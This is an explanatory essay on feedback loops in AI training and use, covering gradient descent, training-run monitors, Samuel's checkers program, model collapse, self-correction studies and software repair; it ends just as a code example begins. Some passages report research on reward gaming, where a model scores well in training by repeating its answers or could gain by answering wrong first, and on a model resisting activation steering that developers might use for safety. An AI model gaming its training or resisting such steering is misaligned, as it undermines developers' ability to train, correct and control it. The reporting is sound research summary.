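This method is called gradient descent. The loss is ½(2w − 6)², which is the same as (a/2)(w − w\*)² with a = 4 and w\* = 3. Its gradient is a(w − w\*), so each round of training does this:

w(t+1) = w(t) − s·a(w(t) − w\*)

In terms of the error, e(t) = w\* − w(t), this becomes:

e(t+1) = (1 − s·a) e(t)

This is the simplest controller again, with s·a as the gain, so training settles if s·a is between 0 and 2. Here are three step sizes, each starting from a weight of 0:

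| Step size s | Gain s·a | Multiplier | Successive weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0, 1.2, 1.92, 2.35 | Approaches 3 from below |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0, 4.8, 1.92, 3.65 | Overshoots every time, but settles at 3 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 0, 7.2, −2.88, 11.23 | Overshoots by more every time |

The program has only the distance and the fare, not the rate of £3 per kilometre. It uses the fare as its reference, so if the driver overcharged and the trip should have cost £5, it will still settle on 3.

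The gain also depends on the data. If the trip were 10 kilometres instead of 2, a would be 100, and a step size of 0.1 would multiply the error by −9 each time.

A language model trains in the same four steps. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the loss is larger when it gave a lower probability to the token that came next. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls training a closed loop in the sense of control theory.

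### Where large networks differ

With many weights, the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others, but plain gradient descent uses the same step size for all of them. If the curvature a is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the step size s has to stay below 0.02 to keep the first direction stable. Near that limit, the error in the second direction shrinks by only about 2% per step and takes about 114 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

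The larger difference is that the curvature, a, changes during training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how long it can be treated as constant. They trained a language model with 150 million weights, stopped at intervals, replaced the real loss with a fixed quadratic approximation, and continued training on that. Near the end of training, the approximation predicted the fall in the real loss to within 10% for up to a tenth of the whole run. Near the start, it stayed that accurate for at most 0.3% of the run.

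Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, estimate curvature by finding the smallest step that would make the loss go up. Typically the curvature falls at first and then climbs to about 2/s, where, according to the simple formula, training should become unstable. Yet the curvature then stops climbing and oscillates around that value, and training doesn't diverge. Researchers call this state the edge of stability. They had mostly seen the climb in small networks, but Kalra and colleagues found it in a model with 7 billion weights.

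*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes how the weights start to oscillate when the curvature of the loss gets too high. The oscillations move the network to a region of lower curvature, but they also slow training. This is a negative feedback loop, though the training program contains no explicit instruction for it. Its reference value is 2/s, where s is a step size that engineers chose for other reasons.

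Most training programs also carry over part of their earlier steps, which engineers call momentum. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, treat momentum as a filter with a gain. If each step keeps 90% of the previous one, the gain is 10. They trained small image-recognition networks with ten such filters and many step sizes. After they multiplied each step size by the filter's gain, the curves for loss and curvature almost coincided until training approached the edge of stability.

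Chance matters too, because each step uses only a small batch of the data. Meterez and colleagues give an example in which each batch multiplies the error by either 0 or −2, with equal probability. Any single run will almost certainly reach zero and stay there, but the average squared error doubles at every step because a few very unlucky runs dominate it. In their experiments, training with small and medium batches was near a limit set by this kind of noise.

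### When the loss jumps

Engineers therefore add other loops around gradient descent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of six language models. Every 30 minutes, a monitor read the largest model's recent losses. If ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and one of them was above 1.2, the monitor returned the run to a saved checkpoint.

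Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 hit another spike there. Training got past this point only after resuming from step 196,000. More spikes appeared later, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before resuming from step 200,000 solved the problem.

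An Erlang supervisor would have reached its restart limit and stopped much sooner. The K2 Team deliberately left out such a limit, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who then decides how far back to go. Pre-training the largest model required going back past the latest checkpoint 40 times in all.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's checkers program, which he and Wiener later argued about, was an early case of learning by correction. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program scored a board position. It added up terms such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a coefficient. Samuel supplied 38 terms, of which the program used 16 at a time, and a separate term for the advantage in pieces. He didn't supply the coefficients or even their signs, so the program had to work out whether each term counted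 for or against a position.

Unlike a taxi fare, a position in the middle of a game has no known correct score, so Samuel had his program check its earlier scores against later ones. At each turn, it looked several moves ahead, assumed the best play by both sides, and worked back to a score for the current position. It then compared this with the score it had given the position at its previous turn. Samuel called the difference delta. If the earlier score was 10 and the new one was 14, delta was 4, and the terms that had contributed positively to the earlier score needed more weight. The later score was usually better because looking ahead makes up for some of the faults in a scoring formula.

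For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta, and it set the coefficients from these correlations. At each update, the correlation moved 1/N of the way towards 1 if the two signs matched, or towards −1 if they didn't. This too is the simplest controller, with a gain of 1/N. N rose from 16 to 256 as a term was used more, so the gain fell and old experience became harder to overturn.

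Samuel's program learned from its own later scores, and he noted in a footnote that it could make its earlier and later scores agree by using only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Delta would then be zero, and the program would learn nothing about checkers. To prevent this, he set the piece-advantage term himself and did not let the program alter it. He called the term's sign one of the program's instructions "defining its task". If the sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would make it better at that game.

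For self-play, Samuel divided the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its coefficients after every move, while Beta kept its own fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated its scoring system as faulty and set its largest coefficient to zero. This change was drastic, but it could free Alpha from a dead end.

The first trials were unstable. In one early version, Alpha compared new scores with old ones that it had calculated before its latest corrections. Samuel likened the resulting oscillations to those caused by long delays in a feedback loop. In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. The program played extremely poorly at first, but by the end people were describing it as a better-than-average player. Samuel then made several changes, such as introducing new terms less often, and in the next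 28 games Alpha won 18, drew 6 and lost 4.

The paper's abstract states that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who programmed it. The detailed results come from games against Beta and amateur opponents, so they are weaker evidence than a recorded match with Samuel would be. Still, the program could have overtaken him, because he only had to list things that might matter and provide a way to test them. He had found some of the terms more or less by accident. According to the biographical sketch *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the program later beat the Connecticut champion, then ranked fourth in the country, but one game is thin evidence of how well it would have done against such players regularly.

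### How can the rules change?

Turing argued that a machine can learn while its basic rules stay fixed, because learning changes only rules of a "rather less pretentious kind", which are valid for a time. He was answering the objection that a machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it, so they must already cover everything it will do after it learns. That seems to leave nothing for learning to change. He compared his solution with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while the laws made under it change.

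The coefficients of Samuel's program are part of the stored state, s, in the earlier rule for a machine's next state, F(s, x). Learning changes s, and therefore how the program will respond to the next position, but F stays the same. Samuel's learning routine took up 650 instructions, which did not change over the course of the games. A program can also rewrite its learning routine, but some other fixed rule then determines how it does so, even if the only fixed rules are those the processor follows to carry out instructions.

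The same division applies to a modern language model. People write the training procedure and the architecture, which specifies how the weights combine to produce an output. They also choose the loss and select the data, but nobody writes the weights. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has about 379 billion weights, which would take a person 12,000 years to write down at one per second.

Samuel's 1959 program was also easier to interpret than a large network. Each of its coefficients belonged to a term with a meaning, so Samuel could look at the list and see, for example, that the program had learned to favor mobility. An individual weight in a large network usually has no such meaning. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would largely be unable to tell what was happening inside it, and he thought this made Lovelace's view of what machines can do look strange.

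### Told or grown?

People still disagree about whether such a system does what it was told. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* argues that the computer still does "whatever we know how to order it to do", through elementary operations on bits. Defenders of this view can treat the learning rule and the data as instructions like any others, and training as a calculation, even though its result is a long list of weights.

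In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled the chapter on how companies make AI "Grown, Not Crafted". In the chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, they accept that AIs are code running on computers, but argue that AIs are unlike traditional handcrafted software and violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions.

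Both sides agree that programs execute their instructions, so they mostly disagree about what counts as telling. Suppose two managers are each training a taxi clerk. One tells the clerk to charge £3 per kilometre. The other hands over a thousand old receipts and says to charge like that. Both clerks may do exactly as they were told, but only the first manager has to know the rate. The second may not know that some of the receipts came from a driver who overcharged tourists, and the clerk will then learn to overcharge tourists too.

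Training data resembles the receipts. It can be called a set of instructions, but then the sources of those instructions include millions of strangers who wrote web pages for other reasons, and sometimes other AI models. This keeps the execution claim true but gives up the foresight and intention claims, which are what most people want when they ask for assurance that a program does as it is told.

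The comparison with growing things also has limits, because engineers choose every part of the training procedure, whereas a gardener doesn't design the seed or choose how it grows. The K2 Team published checkpoints from every stage so others can study how its models developed. The comparison does hold for repairs, though. If the clean-up program deletes the wrong files, its author can find the faulty line and change it. A model's bad habit usually doesn't come from a single faulty line, so engineers change the data or the loss and train the model again.

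### What happens after training

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while someone uses it. Farid describes text generation as a process that runs with fixed weights, and training as a separate, slower process that changes them. The program that corrected the errors in training is no longer running during use.

The model can still adapt to what is in its context, the text it is working with. If a user corrects the way it writes dates, the correction becomes part of the input for the next answer, and the dates will probably be right for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation, the model goes back to its old date format. Some products save notes and add them to later contexts, which makes the correction last longer but does not change the model's weights.

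This adaptation can closely resemble training. Farid reviews research on simplified versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. When the model has to fit a line to examples in its context, a single layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on those examples. The result lasts only while the model processes that context.

In continual learning, a system keeps changing its weights as it gains experience. Samuel's Alpha did this in 1959, even when it played against people. One risk of learning this way is that an opponent's bad play can mislead the program, as frequently happened with Alpha. When an opponent blundered, Alpha's position improved for reasons unrelated to its own evaluation, and the program credited the wrong terms. Samuel made it respond more cautiously when a position turned out better than expected.

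In late 2026, developers still usually train a model, release it with fixed weights, and use what they learn in further training or a new version. A major difficulty with changing the weights is that new skills can displace old ones. Kalra and colleagues studied this by training a model further on mathematics and measuring how large a step in that training it could take before its loss on the original kind of data began to rise. Steps above that limit gave better results on school mathematics problems, while smaller steps gave better results on a broad test of general reasoning. Mixing some of the original data into the training raised the limit.

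The K2 Team partly avoided the difficulty by training five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. It then merged their weights into one model, which kept most of each copy's gains. The merging took a few minutes, but it happened before release, and a user who finds an error in the finished model can't repeat the process.

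### Learning from its own output

The taxi program learns from a fare that doesn't depend on its prediction. If a model is instead trained on its own outputs, the reference changes with the model, and the loop can change from negative to positive feedback.

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and correctly 40%. Its developer has no answer key, so the developer collects the model's answers in pairs and keeps only the pairs that agree. Both answers are wrong in 36% of pairs and right in 16%, so 69% of the kept pairs are wrong. A new model that copies those proportions will be wrong 69% of the time. The figure rises to 84% after a second round and 96% after a third.

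If the first model had been wrong only 40% of the time, the same procedure would have reduced the error rate to 31%, then 16%, then 4%. The loop makes whichever answer is more common at the start even more common. With an answer key, the developer could have kept only the right answers, and the loop would have corrected the model from either starting point.

Rare material can also vanish by chance. If a phrase appears in one output in 1,000 and the next model trains on 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, leaving the model no example to learn from. Researchers call this decline over successive generations model collapse. Adding fresh text written by people can reintroduce lost phrases.

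Training on machine-written text doesn't have to make a model worse. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training, and the finished models are competitive with other open models of their size. This is good evidence that developers can use such text on a large scale, but weaker evidence about what happens when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models. The team also used a great deal of web text, and it chose the mixture by predicting its effect on benchmark scores, which are a standard outside the text.

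Positive feedback did appear elsewhere in the project. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful methods more likely. Those methods then appear more often in the next batch and are reinforced again, while other methods are tried less. This loop would narrow the range of methods even if the checker scored every answer correctly. When the K2 Team trained its smallest model this way on mathematics, the variety of its outputs collapsed, so the team alternated between mathematics and coding.

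A similar loop can form without any training, because a language model's output goes back into its context. Farid studied repetition in small models, where each repetition makes the next more likely, up to a point. He tried to break the loop in GPT-2, an early language model, in three ways: making the choice of words more random once a loop began, deleting the text back to where the loop started, and adjusting the randomness by feedback. All three removed exact repetitions, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed level of randomness. They changed how the next word was chosen but left the cause of the repetition in the context.

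The K2 Team had the same trouble with two of its smaller models, which became prone to repetitive loops after extensive training on long tasks. The team collected examples of these loops from the models' own outputs, paired them with better alternatives, and trained the models to prefer the alternatives.

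## Can a language model correct its own answers?

The K2 Team could retrain models that had become prone to repeating themselves. Someone using a finished model can't change its weights but can ask it to check its answer and try again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information, such as a search result or an answer key. The model then has to find the mistake using the same weights that produced it.

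A language model that revises its answers can introduce errors as well as correct them. Revision helps overall only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils, which depends partly on how many were right to begin with.

### Two rates

Suppose that a model answers a share p of questions correctly and then revises every answer. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right. The corruption rate, g, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The change in accuracy is

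(1 − p)c − pg

Suppose a model's accuracy is p before revision, and revising corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share g of its right ones. Its accuracy stays the same when c is p/(1 − p) times g. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this holds exactly for any set of answers scored before and after a revision. The more accurate the model is, the larger c must be relative to g. At 75% accuracy there are three right answers for every wrong one, so c has to be 3 times g. At 95% there are nineteen, so c has to be 19 times g. Because c can't exceed 100%, a model with 95% accuracy will become less accurate by revising if it spoils more than about 5.3% of its right answers, even if it fixes every wrong one.

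How often a model corrects wrong answers or spoils right ones depends on the revision method and the questions as well as the model. Reitich gave one small model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve the problems again. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. After seeing Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

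If the model revises again and again at constant rates, each round turns an accuracy of p into p(1 − g) + (1 − p)c. The accuracy stops changing at c/(c + g), and each round multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − c − g. This is the simplest controller again, with a gain of c + g. With c at 30% and g at 10%, the limit is 75%:

| Accuracy at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
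|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 66% | 69.6% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% | 82.2% | 79.3% | 75% |

So the loop is stable, but it settles on an accuracy that nobody chose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it on eight models over five rounds. In each round, they showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again. They could predict the later rounds fairly well from the first. The limit is an upper bound, as they call it, only for a model that starts below it, because a model that starts above it gets worse.

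Constant rates are a strong assumption, since the easiest mistakes presumably get fixed first, but Yang and colleagues found the rates steady enough for their predictions to work. They also tried giving the models a perfect check on which answers were already right, which makes g zero, and accuracy climbs towards 100%.

### Asking for a second look

Early reports of self-correction were optimistic, partly because some experiments used the answer key to stop the model from revising right answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated several of these experiments without the key. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, attempted 200 school mathematics problems, reviewed its solutions, and answered again. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one revision and 178 after two. When the researchers used the answer key, its score rose to 195.

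Reitich worked out from these totals that GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, since it had only nine wrong answers to fix and ended up with eight fewer right answers overall. It could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its mistakes. With the answer key it couldn't spoil any right answers, so it must have fixed exactly four wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They found two other reasons why earlier results had looked so good. One was a weak first prompt. On a writing task with required words, revision seemed to help until the researchers put the full instructions in the first prompt, which raised the first draft's score from 53 to 82. Revision then lowered it to 75. The other reason was that a model that revises gets more attempts. On school mathematics, three copies of GPT-3.5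 that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem, while a simple majority vote of nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

These models are now very old, and later results are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and questions about cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on reading comprehension.

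The model with the largest gain in mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 17.4% to 43.0% accuracy. It corrected 381 of its wrong answers (35%) but changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones (19.1%). If it had started at 75% accuracy, the same two rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 5.6 percentage points instead of raising it by 25.5.

The starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured 88% for a model of about the same size on problems from the same collection. Some of Zhang's first prompts asked only for an answer, so a weak first prompt may again explain part of the gain, which could have come from giving the model another chance to work the problem out.

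The wording of the request matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same answers about short texts. All five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while pushing the models harder to change their answers made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

### Which mistakes can a model find?

A stronger model can be worse at correcting its own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) compared three older models on 500 of the more complicated school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest with 94% accuracy, fixed 5 of its 30 errors, or 17%. GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its 168 errors, and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29% of its 148.

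Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic slips, which they can catch on a second look. This is plausible, since the problems a strong model gets wrong are likely to be hard. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two results. The models also classified their own errors, which is a weakness in a study of whether they understand those errors. Li asked for revisions of wrong answers only, so the experiment doesn't measure corruption rates.

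Li also asked the models whether each wrong solution was correct. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors and Claude only 10%, although Claude fixed slightly more of its own. A model can evidently fix a mistake without identifying it first, by solving the problem again, and it can also identify a mistake but make another when it tries again.

The kind of task probably matters more than the strength of the model. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, included a type of logic puzzle called SAT. The solver has to make each of several variables true or false so that every one of a list of conditions holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going down the list. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Here are some of their results, converted into the two rates:

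| Task and model | First accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| Logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

On the expert questions, Claude Haiku changed three-quarters of its right answers, but its score still rose slightly because it had few right answers to begin with. Many of those were probably lucky guesses.

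In the logic puzzles, a model can check its answer against the stated conditions, which don't depend on its own judgment of the answer. An expert question about chemistry provides nothing similar to check against. A model that gets the chemistry wrong the first time will probably get it wrong on the second reading too, much as two programmers can make the same mistake about geometry. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate about 23 kinds of reasoning problem by how easy the answers were to check, and revision tended to help more on the kinds rated easier.

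Claude Haiku showed one clear case of revising for its own sake when it played Codenames, a game in which a player gives one-word clues to a partner. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

### When to keep the first answer

Because revision can do harm, Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask a model for a second answer, using signals from the first such as the model's confidence. For one model on reading comprehension, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For another model, on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision produced none of this gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because some classifiers may not have been tested entirely on new questions.

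Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) took the comparison with control engineering literally in *CyberCorrect*. Their program estimates how wrong an answer is from three signals: whether five separate attempts agree, the model's stated confidence, and whether each step of the reasoning follows from the one before. It then prompts the model for a specific repair, returns to the previous version if the estimated error rises, and stops if the answer starts to alternate. On the researchers' own set of 440 problems, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58.4% to 79.8%, compared with 67.5% for a majority vote of five attempts.

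But the error signal still comes from the model. If all five attempts share a mistake and the model is confident about it, the estimated error will be low and the program won't correct the answer. The program also goes back to an earlier version only when the estimated error rises, so it can't undo a change from right to wrong if the estimate doesn't rise.

### When the feedback is perfect

A revision can fail because the model did not detect the error, or because it had a correct account of the error and failed to act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that an ordinary program can check, such as using an exact number of words or putting a given word in a given position. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, so the model did not have to detect errors itself. The model could revise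 up to eight times, and it succeeded if any draft met all the rules.

Average success rates over three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 92.8%. Size alone didn't explain the differences. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many weights, succeeded 56.0% of the time.

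To test whether the better models had simply written better first drafts, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models the same drafts to revise to an exact length. Llama still succeeded more often than the other three, by 42 to 77 percentage points.

They then measured how much each model changes a draft's length when asked to. Suppose that a draft has 112 words and the target is 100. The report is then a request to remove 12 words, and a perfect reviser removes exactly 12. The model's gain is the actual change divided by the requested change. If it removes 6 words, its gain is 0.5, and if it removes 18, its gain is 1.5 and the draft is now too short. By changing the target while keeping the draft the same, the researchers could plot the actual change against the requested change. For a perfect reviser, the plot is a straight line on which the two are equal.

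The real curves varied in shape. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words when asked to cut, and to add too few when asked to add. Another Qwen model, 30B-A3B, typically left the length unchanged when asked to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20. Engineers call such a range a dead zone. A draft that gets within 10 words of its target may stay there, however often the program reports the difference. This model met the length rules in only 15.4% of cases.

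The curves were much the same on a new set of texts, so they describe something fairly stable about each model. Training the models to follow instructions changed the curves in different ways. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to some requests for cuts, and the training mostly fixed this. Similar training made a Qwen model of the same size less likely to increase the error but more likely to leave the length unchanged.

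When a model failed, it usually got stuck. In about 85% of the failures on length, at least one draft was exactly the same as an earlier one, and more than half ended with the same draft three times in a row. To test whether having the earlier drafts in context kept the models stuck, the researchers took 203 stuck cases from two models and deleted the history, leaving only the task, the latest draft and the report. This made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for one model and 49 for the other, but final success rose only to 22% and 8%. In other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made it harder to get unstuck.

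Perfect feedback was enough for the best models on these tasks, but not for many of the smaller ones. Few real tasks come with a complete list of errors. Programming comes closer than most because a programmer can run tests.

### Training a model to correct itself

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks through prompting alone. It found better results with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training. The obvious way to train a model to correct itself is to have it imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones.

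In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a model on examples of corrected mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at fixing the mistakes in the examples but worse at fixing the new ones it was making. It also learned to leave its answers almost unchanged. A model can score well in training by improving its first answer and then repeating it, without learning to revise.

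Reinforcement learning solves the first problem because the model trains on its own current mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't solve the second, so Kumar and colleagues developed a two-stage method called SCoRe. The first stage trains the second answer while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to fix. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first.

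Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and that the bonus is twice the change in score from the first answer to the second. Counting both scores and the bonus, two right answers earn 2 points and two wrong answers earn 0. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, and a right answer followed by a wrong one loses 1. The bonus therefore heavily penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also rewards fixing a mistake more than being right both times, so a model could in theory score higher by getting its first answer wrong. A penalty for moving too far from the original model works against this, and in the experiment first answers became more accurate.

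These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the last two columns as shares of all problems:

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

On mathematics, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. In programming, it also learned to fix more wrong answers, and the share of all problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% before training to 15.2% after.

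Training used an answer key, but the model had no key during the test. As in the taxi example, the effects of the reference used in training remained in the weights.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a model that was not asked for a second answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the company rewarded the model only for accuracy and for putting its reasoning in the right format. During training, its responses grew longer and it began to go back over what it had written, often after words such as "wait", though nobody had given it examples of this or a rule telling it to do so. The text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company therefore first trained the released model on a few thousand examples of more readable reasoning.

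*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites cases in which models reflected on their answers before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training did not create the habit. Silver and colleagues tested this more directly. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and then let the first model continue as if it had written the error itself. In one problem, the inserted text gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B continued with 1.5, then wrote that the rate in the problem was 1.2, and recalculated.

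On school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B got 43% of the answers right after a planted error, compared with 96% without one. After such errors, models with fewer than 30 billion weights mostly got around 10% right, and DeepSeek-R1 got 89%. This supports the view that training strengthens an ability that large models already have. However, another model chose the planted errors, so they may have been easier to spot than the model's own.

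Many leading models now reason at length before they answer, so they do much of their correcting while producing the first answer. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* that adding separate correction steps to models trained to reason took a lot of time and gained little.

Researchers are still trying to make the training more efficient. If a model rarely fixes its mistakes, the training has few corrections to reward. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) measured this in models that work with images. Even when the researchers inserted a word like "wait", at most 0.3% of attempts went from wrong to right, so they trained on paired attempts to get more examples of corrections. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models on single steps. After a wrong step, the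 training makes a correction more likely and another wrong step less likely, so the model can learn from a mistake without first reaching a wrong final answer.

Judging answers and solving problems also seem to be connected. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model only to judge whether its answers were correct improved the answers themselves. But the model needs some reasoning ability to build on. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), when models reasoned poorly in Korean, reinforcement learning alone did not teach them to correct their mistakes in that language.

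### Getting back on topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed the model's internal calculations rather than planting errors in the text. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers find patterns in these numbers that go with particular topics, then add one of these patterns to push the model towards its topic.

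The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering it at every token towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked how to calculate a probability and steered the model towards positions of the human body. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote, "Wait, I made a mistake!" and, although the steering was still on, explained probability reasonably well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

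In 4,877 steered runs, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted its answer 7.4% of the time, and in 3.8% of the runs the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of runs. Without steering, none of the five models restarted in a combined 7,892 runs. The model had no special training in correcting itself, and no programmer had written a rule for getting back on topic. Every restart still followed from the weights, the text and the added numbers, as the execution claim requires.

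Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the restarts can be explained without assuming that the model senses interference in its own activations. The researchers took the off-topic beginnings of steered answers and gave them to the same model, with steering off, as if it had just written them. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in comparable steered runs. About 95% of the restarts with steering off improved the answer, compared with about half with steering on. The result also makes the zero restarts in 7,892 undisturbed answers less surprising, because those answers were good and gave the model no off-topic text to react to.

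Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, since the steering continues. Recent text influences what comes next, so a model that has just written a few good sentences might carry on in the same way. To test this, the researchers gave the steered model some on-topic text of the same length. What it wrote next scored 30, compared with 9 without the added text and 54 after a natural restart. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal mechanism, or a correction in the model's own words may just be a stronger reminder of the question.

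The researchers found some evidence of a mechanism in 26 internal features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching them off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of runs, while switching off comparable features chosen at random did not reduce successful recoveries. But about half of the 26 were more active when the answer was on topic, so the features don't simply detect off-topic answers.

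When the researchers trained a smaller Llama model on invented examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. A prompt instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic worked better for the large model, raising its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8% of runs.

Developers can also use activation steering to make a model safer or more honest. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same recovery could counteract this steering, because the model cannot distinguish helpful interventions from harmful ones.

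## Can software repair its own code?

A language model that revises an answer changes only its output, so it can make the same mistake in the next conversation. A lasting repair has to change the program. In *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Biology?*, Tristram (2003) asked how close programmers had come to software that corrects problems nobody had thought of. The software consultant Tom DeMarco told her there was nothing very persuasive yet. He said that software doesn't break but is "flawed to begin with", so a program that heals itself has to create things that were not there when its author wrote it.

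Six years later, a program could do this for a few kinds of fault. Today's repair programs handle many more, though people usually still approve the results.

### A loop of guesses and tests

A test is an input together with the result the program should give. Most repair programs use tests in a loop like this:

1. Find a test that fails, or an input that makes the program crash.
2. Work out which lines of code are probably responsible.
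3. Propose a change to them, which programmers call a patch.
4. Run all the tests on the patched program.
5. If every test passes, keep the patch. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

The expected results are the reference, and the failed tests are the error signal. Suppose that a cash machine runs this code:

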